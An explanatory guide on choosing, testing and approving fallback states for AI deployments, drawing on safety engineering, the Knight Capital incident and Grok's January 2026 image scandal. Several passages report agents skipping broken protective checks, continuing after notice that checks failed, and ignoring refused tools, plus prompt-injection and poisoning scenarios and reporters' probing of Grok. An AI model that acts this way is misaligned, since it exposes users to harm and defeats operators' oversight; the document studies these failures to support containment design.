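# Safe Fallback States for AI Systems: Choosing, Testing and Approving Them Before Launch

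## What a degraded mode is and which failures it must cover

A degraded mode is a designed way of running a system with some of its capabilities removed or replaced. The idea is older than AI. The US standards agency NIST lists nuclear power plants, air traffic control and civilian space missions among the operations whose systems can revert to a predefined "safe mode" under certain conditions. AI systems need similar modes because a model can go offline, give bad answers or come under attack while people still depend on the service around it.

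A shop's support chatbot might run on a large language model, software that composes a fresh answer to each question. When the model malfunctions, the shop switches the chat window to a static FAQ, a fixed page of questions and answers that staff wrote and checked beforehand. Customers can still find the opening hours, the returns policy and a phone number, but they can't have a conversation or get answers about their own orders.

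Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can operate other software by itself, to look up and correct records in a customer database. If the agent starts making corrections nobody requested, the company withdraws the agent's write access. The agent can still find records and answer questions about them, and staff enter the corrections by hand.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small language model writes the hints. If the model fails, the game shows generic hints from a template instead, and it remains fully playable even if the model never returns a usable response.

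### Target state, trigger, switch and repair

Planning starts with the workload, which is one AI deployment with its own users, permissions and consequences. A retailer that runs a support chatbot and a refund agent on the same model has two workloads, because a wrong answer and a wrong payment do different harm. For each workload, the operator chooses a target state, which is the degraded mode or full stop it should enter when something goes wrong. A trigger is the condition or human decision that starts the move to that state. The fallback is whatever does some or all of the work while the normal AI path is off, such as an FAQ page, a member of staff or another model.

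In a hypothetical example, a refund agent starts paying some refunds twice at 14:00. A monitor on total payments raises an alarm at 14:25, the duty manager decides to act at 14:35, and engineers have revoked the agent's permission to make payments by 14:40.

- The trigger is the manager's decision, and the switch is the revocation of the payment permission.
- The target state is "the agent drafts refunds, staff pay them".
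- The time to safe state is 40 minutes, because the count runs from the start of the fault until the target state is fully in force. The alarm came 25 minutes into it.
- Twelve refunds have approval but no payment yet. They are in-flight work, actions begun but not finished when the mode changes, and somebody has to decide whether they go through.
- Thirty customers already have double payments. Reversing those is a compensating action, a later action that offsets a completed one.

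Finding out why the agent paid twice is part of repair. It may take weeks, and every step in the list can be taken before it is finished. If the retailer had never agreed on a target state, the manager would have had to improvise, deciding during the incident what the system should do instead. A drill, a planned exercise in which the operator actually switches on the degraded mode, would show whether engineers can revoke the permission in five minutes.

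NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, makes the same distinctions. Its Safe Mode control leaves the organisation to specify which conditions to detect (the trigger) and which restrictions then apply (the target state). A separate control covers recovery and switching off any interim arrangements afterwards. Another NIST control, which Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reprints, leaves the organisation to specify the state itself, the failures, the components and whatever the system must preserve while it fails. An operator who cannot specify these for a chatbot does not yet have a target state for it.

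### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Safety engineers classify systems by what they still do after a fault, but they don't always use their terms consistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found "fail-operational" used both for systems that keep working fully and for systems that keep just enough function to reach a defined state. Usage in computer security is looser. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* gives an official definition of "fail safe" as automatic protection of programs or processing systems when a failure is detected, which does not specify whether the service continues.

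Stolte and colleagues classify systems by what happens under a specific combination of faults, *f*. They ask whether the system is still in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk, and whether it still provides its specified function. They record both answers as a single number, *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is safe and functioning, 0 if it is safe but not functioning, and −1 if it is unsafe. Where the function continues, they compare the available performance, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙ, which is the level expected without faults.

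| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ | An electronic steering system loses one of two motors, and the other can supply all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙ | A combustion engine in "limp home" mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | An automated vehicle abandons its trip and pulls over |
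| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The system cannot maintain a safe state |

(The stable state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip has its own name, the minimal risk condition.)

The steering example also shows that a label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The faulty motor is fail-safe because it goes limp and stops steering, while the steering system as a whole is fail-operational or fail-degraded, depending on the strength of the other motor. Similarly, when the database agent loses write access, its editing function is fail-safe and the agent as a whole is fail-degraded. The label also depends on the system's intended function, so the operator has to write that down before choosing a label. For example, a static FAQ is a fail-degraded chatbot if the chatbot's job was to answer common questions, and a fail-safe one if its job was to resolve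 individual complaints.

A label also holds only for the faults that somebody considered. Stolte and colleagues point out that one uncovered combination of faults is enough to invalidate a label given to a whole system. They call their scheme primarily theoretical, and it depends on engineers having specified the system sufficiently and taken full account of its technological limits. Those conditions are hard to meet for a language model. A chatbot that invents a returns policy may have no broken part. The labels are still useful for describing a target state, but a reviewer learns very little when someone calls an AI workload "fail-safe" without naming the failure.

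### Fail-open and fail-closed

The narrower terms "fail open" and "fail closed" describe what happens to requests when a check or component stops working. AI workloads usually have checks around the model, such as a filter that scans messages for attacks. If the filter crashes, a fail-open design lets messages through unscanned and a fail-closed design blocks them. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists failing open as a weakness and attributes it to designers who want to "fail functional" to keep administration and support costs down. The opposite is called "fail secure" in security work. Under the definition in NIST's *fail secure* glossary entry, such a failure can still damage some part of the system.

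cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, the documentation of a plugin that scans an AI agent's messages, sets out the trade. When a scan fails or times out, the plugin blocks the message by default. An operator can change the setting to "allow", which gains availability at the price of security.

Agents can fail open even without such a setting. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke protective steps such as backups, file scans and access checks while agents built on seven language models carried out tasks. The agent went on to the sensitive operation without the protection in 41 of 249 of these runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Across both groups, 39 of those 50 unprotected runs still completed the user's task, so the problem would not have been visible in a log of completed tasks. These rates come from induced faults in a test environment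 and are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Failing closed blocks the message but doesn't specify what the customer sees instead, so it doesn't define a target state either. If the filter stays down all day and there is no FAQ to fall back on, customers can't use the chatbot all day.

### Four failures that need different responses

**The model is unavailable.** The provider has an outage, or requests time out. Ordinary monitoring detects this well, and the standard remedy is failover, an automatic switch to a standby system. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a simulation of this case for a traffic controller that takes priority information from a language model. In each episode the model failed at random with probability *p*, and whenever it failed, the controller switched to a simpler configuration. Expected performance is therefore (1 − *p*) × full performance + *p* × fallback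 performance. The controller kept running but did worse as *p* rose. The simulated controller always detected the failure, but an operator may not detect the other three kinds of failure.

**The model answers but is wrong.** Replies arrive on time but are false or harmful. How much this matters depends on the subject. Microsoft contrasts inaccurate medical information with inaccurate trivia in its advice to security teams. A second model helps if the fault lies in the first, for instance after a bad update, but not if both models consult the same outdated price list. Checked text or human staff are the safer fallback here because no model composes the answer.

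**Somebody has tampered with the model or its data.** *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this can happen, including prompt injection (text that carries hidden instructions to the model) and the poisoning of data, models or tools. Suppose a chatbot answers from a folder of company documents, and an attacker has planted a page there with a false bank account number for payments. The operator spots the bad answer and switches to another vendor's model. The new model searches the same folder and gives customers the same account number.

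*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns more generally that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. It recommends specifying how the loss of each dependency, or of trust in it, changes what the system may do and its fallback. The document folder is such a dependency, so the target state has to disconnect from it. Even the static FAQ is a sound fallback only if its text was not generated from that folder.

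**An agent acts outside its authorised scope.** For example, it deletes a table when asked to write a report, or changes a system that it can reach but is not authorised to change. This can happen even when the model is online and its data is clean. Replacing the model with another that holds the same permissions does not remove the danger, so the operator must remove permissions. Meghnagi and colleagues stress the ability to revoke an agent's access to a single connector (its link to one other system) within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.

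Read-only access protects records from changes but not from disclosure. Meghnagi and colleagues describe an attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, which requires only read access.

The table below applies this reasoning to four common fallbacks. The entries are inferences from how each one works, not test results.

| | Model unavailable | Wrong answers | Tampering | Agent out of scope |
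|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, same documents and permissions | Works | Works if the fault lies in the first model | Fails if the documents are poisoned | Fails |
| Static FAQ | Works for common questions | Works | Works if its text has a clean source | Works only if the agent also loses its tools |
| Read-only access | No help | Stops wrong changes, not wrong answers | Stops changes, not leaks | Stops changes, not leaks |
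| Full stop | Adds nothing | Ends the harm and the service | Ends the harm and the service | Ends new actions, leaves in-flight work |

### What AI changes

Ordinary software can also fail silently, and Microsoft says that most fundamentals of incident response still hold for AI. The differences are of degree, but they directly affect what a degraded mode has to do.

A service can look healthy while its output does harm, because standard monitoring measures whether a server responds and how quickly. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that when a chatbot leaks another user's data, the request still returns a 200 response, the web's code for success. Microsoft warns that organisations without AI-specific monitoring may first hear of an incident from customer complaints or social media. Keeping few logs to protect privacy also leaves investigators less to examine. A trigger based only on error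 rates will therefore catch an outage but can miss every other failure in the table.

The cause of an AI failure often stays unknown for hours, and sometimes is never found. With conventional software, engineers replay the input, trace the defect and patch it. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the next day, and a bad answer can result from a combination of training data, retrieved documents and the user's wording. Operators may therefore have to act before they know which of the four failures they face. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* includes among its success factors at least one containment action that a team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the root cause. This limit doesn't cover the time before the declaration. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that discovers a prompt injection attack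 three weeks after it began. That company could meet Microsoft's standard and still have a time to safe state of three weeks and an hour.

Meanwhile the system keeps working. According to Microsoft, a gap in a safety classifier, the program that screens a model's output, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one. An agent's outputs are actions. A hypothetical agent that alters 20 records a minute would alter 1,200 during an hour's investigation. The operator also cannot count on a message to stop the agent. In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected operations after receiving genuine notice that a check had failed. The switch therefore belongs outside the model, in permissions the agent cannot change.

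## Why the fallback is fixed before launch

An operator who wants to know the cause of a fault before choosing a target state leaves the faulty system running in the meantime. If the system does harm at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the cost of waiting:

*harm = rate of harmful actions × (detection time + decision time + switching time)*

The time to safe state is the sum of detection time, decision time and switching time. Detection time runs from the start of the fault until somebody notices it. Decision time is how long people take to agree on what to do, and switching time is how long they take to do it.

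Suppose a database agent makes 30 changes a minute (all figures here are invented). After a fault, 4% of its changes are wrong, which creates 1.2 bad records a minute. A monitor catches the problem after ten minutes, when there are 12 bad records. If the operator agreed before launch to withdraw write access in such a case, and can do it in two minutes, the total reaches about 14. If staff instead spend 45 minutes debating the options and building a read-only mode, it reaches 66.

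How much of the harm preparation prevents depends heavily on detection:

| Detection time | Bad records with a prepared switch (2 minutes) | Bad records with an improvised one (45 minutes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14 | 66 | 78% |
| 3 hours | 218 | 270 | 19% |

The prepared switch saves 52 records in both rows. An operator who learns of faults from customer complaints would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster switch.

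The formula gives every harmful action the same weight, but often one of them matters far more than the rest. Suppose a fault starts putting wrong bank account numbers in a database at 14:30, and payroll software reads the database at 15:00. A wrong number is only a nuisance before 15:00, but if it is still there when the software reads it, an employee loses their salary. The operator must therefore also keep the total time for detection, decision and switching below the time the fault takes to cause serious harm, which is 30 minutes here. The prepared switch meets this condition because it takes 12 minutes in total, but the improvised one takes 55.

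Car engineers work with the same inequality. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together must fit inside it. The comparison with AI is loose, because engineers can work out the interval for a steering fault from physics, and the reaction is usually automatic. For a chatbot, somebody has to decide how many wrong answers count as serious harm, and the reaction often includes a human decision. Even so, if detection alone takes longer than the interval, no fallback is fast enough, and the operator has to slow the system down, for example by holding each change for 20 minutes before it takes effect.

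Staff spend most of the improvised 45 minutes on work they could have done before launch. They have to find every permission the agent holds, check that the replacement text is correct, and ask the finance team whether it can process refunds by hand. Some of this work takes more than an hour. For example, if the agent reads and writes through a single account, engineers have to split the account in two before they can withdraw write access alone. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), likewise wants operators to plan, from the design stage, where they will detect anomalies and how far they can contain the damage. Before launch, staff can spend an afternoon debating the target state without the agent causing harm in the meantime.

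### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital made erroneous trades for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but few improvised responses to a failure have such a detailed public record. The US securities regulator, the SEC, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

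Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through an automated router that ran on eight servers. In the days before the incident, a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched on the old function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

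According to the SEC, before the market opened an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Within minutes of the start of trading, senior staff saw a symptom of the problem, an unusually large position building up in one account, but they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do about it.

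Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers still held the old function, so flagged orders now triggered it there too.

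Removing the new code failed because the fault lay in the old code, though undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess when a system fails just after an update. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whichever code was to blame, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do that. If losses grew evenly, which is a crude assumption, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting after ten minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $100 million. The true figure depends on how prices moved and on when the staff removed the new code, a time the SEC does not give.

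Knight's engineers were looking for a fault in conventional software. A team whose language model misbehaves is less likely to guess the cause, so it has even more need for a first step that doesn't depend on guessing correctly.

### Grok's image restrictions, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns, and in late December 2025 users began asking that account to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, an average of 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign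 group, used a broader definition and arrived at about three million, including more than 23,000 images of children.

By 3 January the problem was public. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, although a post from a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what its makers knew or intended. Conger and colleagues date the first restriction to 8 January, while *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) dates Grok's announcement to Friday 9 January. At the average rate, Grok would have produced about a million sexualised images in the five days from 3 to 8 January.

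X responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. This cut the number of images considerably, but subscribers could keep generating them, and Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* reported that everyone else could still use the feature on Grok's separate app or website. The British prime minister's office called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January.

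Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that on 14 January X stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, this time for subscribers as well. X also blocked all users from generating such images on the network in places where they are illegal. The restrictions still did not cover the app or the website, as Conger and colleagues noted.

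Nine Reuters reporters then tested what Grok would still produce, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the chatbot for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The reporters wrote these prompts to probe Grok's limits, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also confirmed that Grok's public account had stopped flooding X with sexualised images, so X had restricted publication on its own network much more effectively than it had restricted Grok's ability to make the images.

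The European Commission announced an investigation into the case on 26 January. In October 2026, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported further restrictions on the standalone chatbot for British users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open that month, and Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding against X.

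The public evidence doesn't establish that xAI had no plan or that a plan would have solved the problem. On 31 December Musk had shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and on 6 January X's head of product posted about record engagement. The delay may therefore have been due as much to reluctance as to lack of preparation. A prepared switch lets a company act faster once it decides to, but it does little if the company doesn't want to make that decision.

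The same image generator was available through a public account, a feature inside X, an app and a website, and each restriction left at least one of those routes open. Anyone at the company could have listed the routes before launch. Engineers could then have checked their work against a target state such as "no editing of photographs of real people, by any user, on any route".

### Evidence that prepared procedures help

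Showing that preparation works requires a comparison, since the two incidents were chosen because they went badly. The best comparison comes from surgery.

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the other half. Every team did better with the checklists. Overall, teams missed 6% of the recognised life-saving steps with them and 23% without them.

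The trial's design is strong because each team served as its own comparison, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. However, the patients were simulated, the teams inevitably knew which condition they were in, and the researchers measured the steps teams took rather than lives saved.

The result supports only the narrow claim that skilled people under time pressure forget steps they know, and that a written list in the room reduces this. An engineer who has to revoke an AI system's four permissions in the right order is in a similar position to those teams. The trial doesn't show what belongs on the list, which is the harder problem, and a list of wrong steps would presumably make people more likely to take them. Medicine has decades of evidence on how to treat a cardiac arrest, but nobody has comparable evidence on how to handle a chatbot that has started inventing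 refund policies.

A study of hospital computers is closer to an AI operator's situation, but it is weaker evidence. Hospitals with electronic patient records need paper procedures for when the system is down. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event linked to such downtime. In 35 of the 76 (46%), the downtime procedures were missing or staff had not followed them. In 21 (28%), staff had carried them out successfully. In the other 20, it was unclear whether staff had followed any procedures. Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 of the events, and the problems often involved identifying patients or passing on clinical information.

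The 46% can't be taken as the share of harm that better procedures would have prevented. Staff file a safety report when something has gone wrong, so the data leave out downtimes that passed smoothly, whether or not the ward followed a procedure. Without those downtimes, we can't tell how much the procedures reduced the risk. The 21 events in which staff did carry out the procedures also show that a fallback can work as written and still leave patients at risk.

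One lesson does carry over to AI systems, which is that people can have a fallback and still be unable to use it. A ward that switches to paper faces much the same task as a support team that takes over from a chatbot, since both must find out who they are serving and what has already been promised. Staff on some of the wards in the reports didn't follow the procedures they had, which is a reason not to assume that an untested fallback will work. A ward does have an advantage over an AI operator in that everyone notices at once when the screen goes blank.

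### The opposite mistake: stopping too much

A team without a prepared partial state may also take the one drastic step it knows how to take and turn everything off. Japan's AI Safety Institute treats this as a central problem. Its framework, which it calls AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System), sorts AI systems by two properties. Observability is how well the operator can see what the system is doing and why. Controllability is how precisely the operator can intervene. They combine into four quadrants:

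| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | The ideal: staff find the faulty part and contain it quickly | "Limited control": staff can recognise the anomaly but can't intervene |
| **Not observable** | "Limited observation": staff can't identify the cause and take excessive countermeasures | "Unmanaged": staff can neither see the problem nor contain it |

The institute expects staff to stop a system more than necessary when they can intervene but can't see the cause of a problem. Low controllability can have the same result. In one of its examples, a chatbot looks up answers in a collection of documents, and some of them turn out to contain personal data. If the operator can't isolate those files, it may have to shut down the whole system.

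In another example, an attacker plants a hidden instruction in the question-and-answer database behind a call centre's AI, which then tells every caller that returns are free. In the bad version, the company can't find the cause, its warehouse fills with returned goods, and it suspends its use of AI. In the good version, monitoring detects the suspicious change, predefined procedures switch the service to a backup FAQ, and customers keep getting correct answers.

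These scenarios are invented, and the institute describes the framework as conceptual. It offers no data on how often operators stop more than they need to or what that costs them. The mechanism is still plausible, and the time-to-harm example can illustrate the cost. Suppose that each bad record costs £50 to correct, so the faulty agent does £60 of damage a minute. Withdrawing write access costs £15 a minute, because staff must type in the changes themselves. A full stop costs £90 a minute, because staff must also do all the lookups.

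While the cause is unknown, the operator can't be sure that the alarm is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Leaving the agent alone then costs *p* × £60 a minute on average, and read-only mode costs £15 whether the alarm is real or not. Read-only mode is therefore the cheaper choice whenever *p* is above 25%. The full stop is never the cheaper choice, because £90 exceeds £60 even when the alarm is certainly real. An operator whose only prepared state is a full stop would be right to hesitate before using it, and the hesitation adds to decision time. (The arithmetic changes if a single bad record could cause harm that money can't repair.)

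### The case for improvisation

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems running, have long been sceptical of plans. Hollnagel (2014), in *Safety-I and Safety-II*, contrasts "work-as-imagined", the version in the procedures, with "work-as-done", the constant adjustment that real conditions require. Woods (2018), in *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility*, examines how systems stretch to handle surprises that their designers did not allow for. On this view, the worst incidents are usually ones that a plan does not cover because its writers did not imagine them. A team that has learned to trust the plan may also keep following it when it no longer fits.

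Knight's history gives this view some support. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for responding to such events with narrow changes meant to stop the exact problem from happening again. Having a separate plan for each past incident would not have helped Knight on 1 August 2012.

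Japan's AI Safety Institute makes a related complaint about AI. It argues that fixed countermeasures may lead to excessive downtime because AI systems change while in use, and that it is hard to determine in advance how much to switch off. Many deployed models don't learn from their users, so the claim that AI systems change in use is too broad. But the documents and tools they use, and the versions their suppliers provide, do change, so a plan written for an earlier configuration may name a component that no longer exists.

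It is also impractical to write a separate response for every combination of failures, because there are too many. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, considers a travel-booking agent that uses eight software tools, each of which is either up or down. That gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, 255 of which include at least one failure. Bholani argues that in practice teams cover the common single failures, and when several tools fail together the software may carry on silently with an incomplete result.

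Bholani proposes a single rule for handling tool failures. His system represents the tools as a network in which each connection has a weight. When a tool fails, the system sets the weight of its connections to infinity and recalculates the lowest-weight route to the goal. For instance, if a payment service and the email service both go down, the refund goes through a second payment service and the customer gets a text message. Bholani tested the system on 19 scenarios he devised himself. It handled all of them correctly, while a conventional workflow with hand-written responses failed silently in three.

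This approach still depends on preparation, because every alternative in the network was there before anything failed. Somebody had to sign up with the second payment service and connect it, and the rule only chooses among options prepared in advance. The same is true of AI-IRS. The AI Safety Institute criticises fixed responses, but it wants the system to hold a registry of predefined containment measures, and its call-centre example ends well because a backup FAQ already exists. Both proposals leave only the choice between measures until the incident.

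Bholani's rule also covers fewer kinds of failure than readers might assume from the number 256. It reacts only to timeouts, error messages and refused connections. A tool that returns a plausible but false order total counts as working, so the count leaves out wrong answers and tampering. When no route is left, his system asks a language model to choose a lesser goal because, he argues, nobody can write such choices down beforehand. That seems too pessimistic for his own example, a refund when no payment service is available. Before launch, an operator can easily decide that the system should record the request, tell the customer it will take longer, and pass it to staff.

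The usual reply to the objection is that an operator needs only a few fallback states, even if many things can trigger a fallback. This reply can be tested on a hypothetical refund agent with eight tools: an identity check, an audit log, an order lookup, a fraud check, a payment service, and three ways of sending messages.

| What is down | Target state | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| The identity check or the audit log, whatever else is down | Full stop | 192 |
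| The order lookup, fraud check or payment service, while the identity check and audit log work | The agent takes down the customer's details, staff handle the refund | 56 |
| Only message services | The agent continues, staff send the missing messages | 7 |
| Nothing | Normal service | 1 |

Three degraded states cover all 255 failures, so the large number of combinations is a problem only for plans that respond to each cause separately. The states also cover causes that nobody listed. For example, a refund agent without permission to pay can't pay twice, whether a bad update or a hidden instruction in a customer's email makes it try.

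However, coarse states can stop functions that could safely continue. If only the audit log is down, the agent could go on telling people the opening hours, but the table's rule is to turn it off. An operator can add a finer state for that case, but each added state is one more that staff have to tell apart under pressure. The best number of states depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does, and no study has measured what that number is for AI systems.

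The reply also fails when the target state depends on the thing that has gone wrong. Staff who handle refunds from the same corrupted order data will repeat the agent's errors, and a restriction that leaves the app and the website open, as X's did, contains only part of the problem. A short menu also doesn't help if the only person allowed to choose from it is asleep. In such cases people have to improvise, and the resilience engineers are right that an organisation should keep the skill and authority to do so.

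But improvising is much easier once the harm has stopped. Engineers can save the logs, run a copy of the model without any permissions, and test theories without each wrong guess costing a customer money. If Knight had disconnected its router, it would still have had to find the server its technician had missed and decide what to do with its unwanted shares, but its position would not have kept growing in the meantime.

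## Choosing the target state for a workload

An operator can't list every fault in advance, but can list what a workload is able to do, so the choice of a target state starts there. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List everything the system can read, say and do.
2. Rank each capability by the harm it can cause and by how hard that harm is to reverse.
3. Ask who is hurt if the system stops.
4. Draft two to four candidate states.
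5. Check that staff can reach each candidate from any point in the system's work, that it doesn't depend on the suspect component, and that it can carry the load.
6. Compare what the surviving candidates cost.
7. Choose one, with a full stop as the last resort.

### Listing and ranking capabilities

The list should be based on the permissions the system holds, including those it has never used. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed governance framework for AI agents, calls such a list a risk register and pairs each capability with the harm it could do. In its hospital example, an agent's access to patient records is paired with the risk that it leaks identifiable data in a summary.

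For the ranking, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) supplies three useful questions. Can anybody restore the previous state? Does the effect stay with the current user, or does it reach someone else? Does the action give another party lasting access? A hypothetical refund agent might come out like this:

| Capability | Can staff undo it? | Who it can affect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Nobody, until the agent repeats what it found | Low |
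| Tell a customer about an order | Not if the wrong person read it | The customer whose order it is | Medium |
| Pay a refund | Only if the company gets the money back | The company | High |
| Change the account that refunds go to | The setting yes, payments already made no | Every customer with a later refund | Highest |

Ready-made rankings save time but need adjusting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks agents' actions in twelve classes. Reading ranks lowest because it has no side effects. Above it are drafting for a person, which is fully reversible, closing a case, which is semi-reversible, and moving funds, which is irreversible. Changing permissions and creating further agents rank higher still. Reading belongs at the bottom only if the agent can't pass on what it reads, so the operator should rank reading records and writing to customers as a pair.

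Reversibility also can't replace a judgement about harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and its software asks for confirmation by default before any action in the top three classes. It warns that an action may be compensable and still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives. A company can return money it took from the wrong customer, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

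The third step is to assess the harm that stopping would cause. A stopped refund agent leaves customers waiting for money, and many will phone, so the call centre needs to know in advance. For some systems, stopping is dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that pulling over, the usual fallback for an automated vehicle, assumes that less motion means less risk and that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. An operator should write down who relies on the workload, how long they can wait, and what they will do in the meantime.

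### Drafting the candidates

The quickest way for an operator to draft a candidate state is to go down the ranked list and decide whether to remove each of the worst capabilities, require a person to approve its use, slow it down, or replace it with something simpler. Khan and colleagues arrange some of these options in escalating order, from limiting the rate of individual tool calls, through pausing the agent and isolating it from sensitive resources, to a permanent kill switch. *Web World Models* (2025) describes successively simpler replacements for software that generates content. Under time pressure, the software serves stored text instead of generating new text, and in the worst case it fills in prewritten templates.

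An agent may keep acting as if it still has a capability that has been removed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) made agents' tools fail and found that the agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with small variations. In one run, an agent noted that all its tools had refused its calls and that it could stop, but it carried on. In another task, an agent never called its unit converter and worked out the answers from memory, scoring 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Some agents did better, and one told the user that its map search was down and suggested alternatives.

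An agent that loses its unit conversion tool and converts from memory is mostly harmless, but one that loses its payment tool and tells a customer the refund is on its way leaves the customer expecting money the agent can't send. Each candidate state therefore needs to specify what the agent tells people about the missing function, ideally in fixed text that the agent doesn't compose.

### Reaching the state in time: the Simplex architecture

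Control engineers have a precise way of asking whether a system can still reach its target state. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) sets it out. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's Simplex architecture combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second.

The system has a simple controller that engineers have verified and a complex one, such as a neural network, that performs better but that nobody can fully verify. A decision module monitors the complex controller and switches to the simple one when necessary.

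Deciding when to hand over to the simple controller is difficult. As *Certified Control* (2021) explains, the designer first identifies a safe region, the states in which nothing bad has happened. The designer then identifies a smaller recovery region within it, the states from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The decision module switches to the simple controller at the boundary of the recovery region.

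Suppose an AI program drives a cart towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second, and a brake can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. The braking distance is *v*²/2*a* = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the cart is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but the brake can no longer prevent a crash. The recovery region, where the brake can still prevent one, therefore ends 2 metres from the wall. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch to the brake at 2.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin as a common technique and calculates it from the fastest possible change in the system's state and the time between checks.

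The same reasoning applies to a company that sends its refunds to the bank in one batch at 17:00. If staff need 20 minutes to cancel the batch, they must start by 16:40 to reach the state "no wrong refund leaves the company". An alarm at 16:50 is too late, even though no money has moved yet. After 17:00, the company can only take compensating actions.

Another lesson from Simplex for choosing a state is that the operator doesn't have to know whether each action is correct. Sha (2008) argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a system can safely carry out a command of unknown correctness if the resulting state is still within the margin for recovery. Similarly, a company that holds every refund for an hour before payment gives staff time to cancel any they find to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, a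 system that applies this principle by collecting an agent's outward actions in an outbox and checking them together before release.

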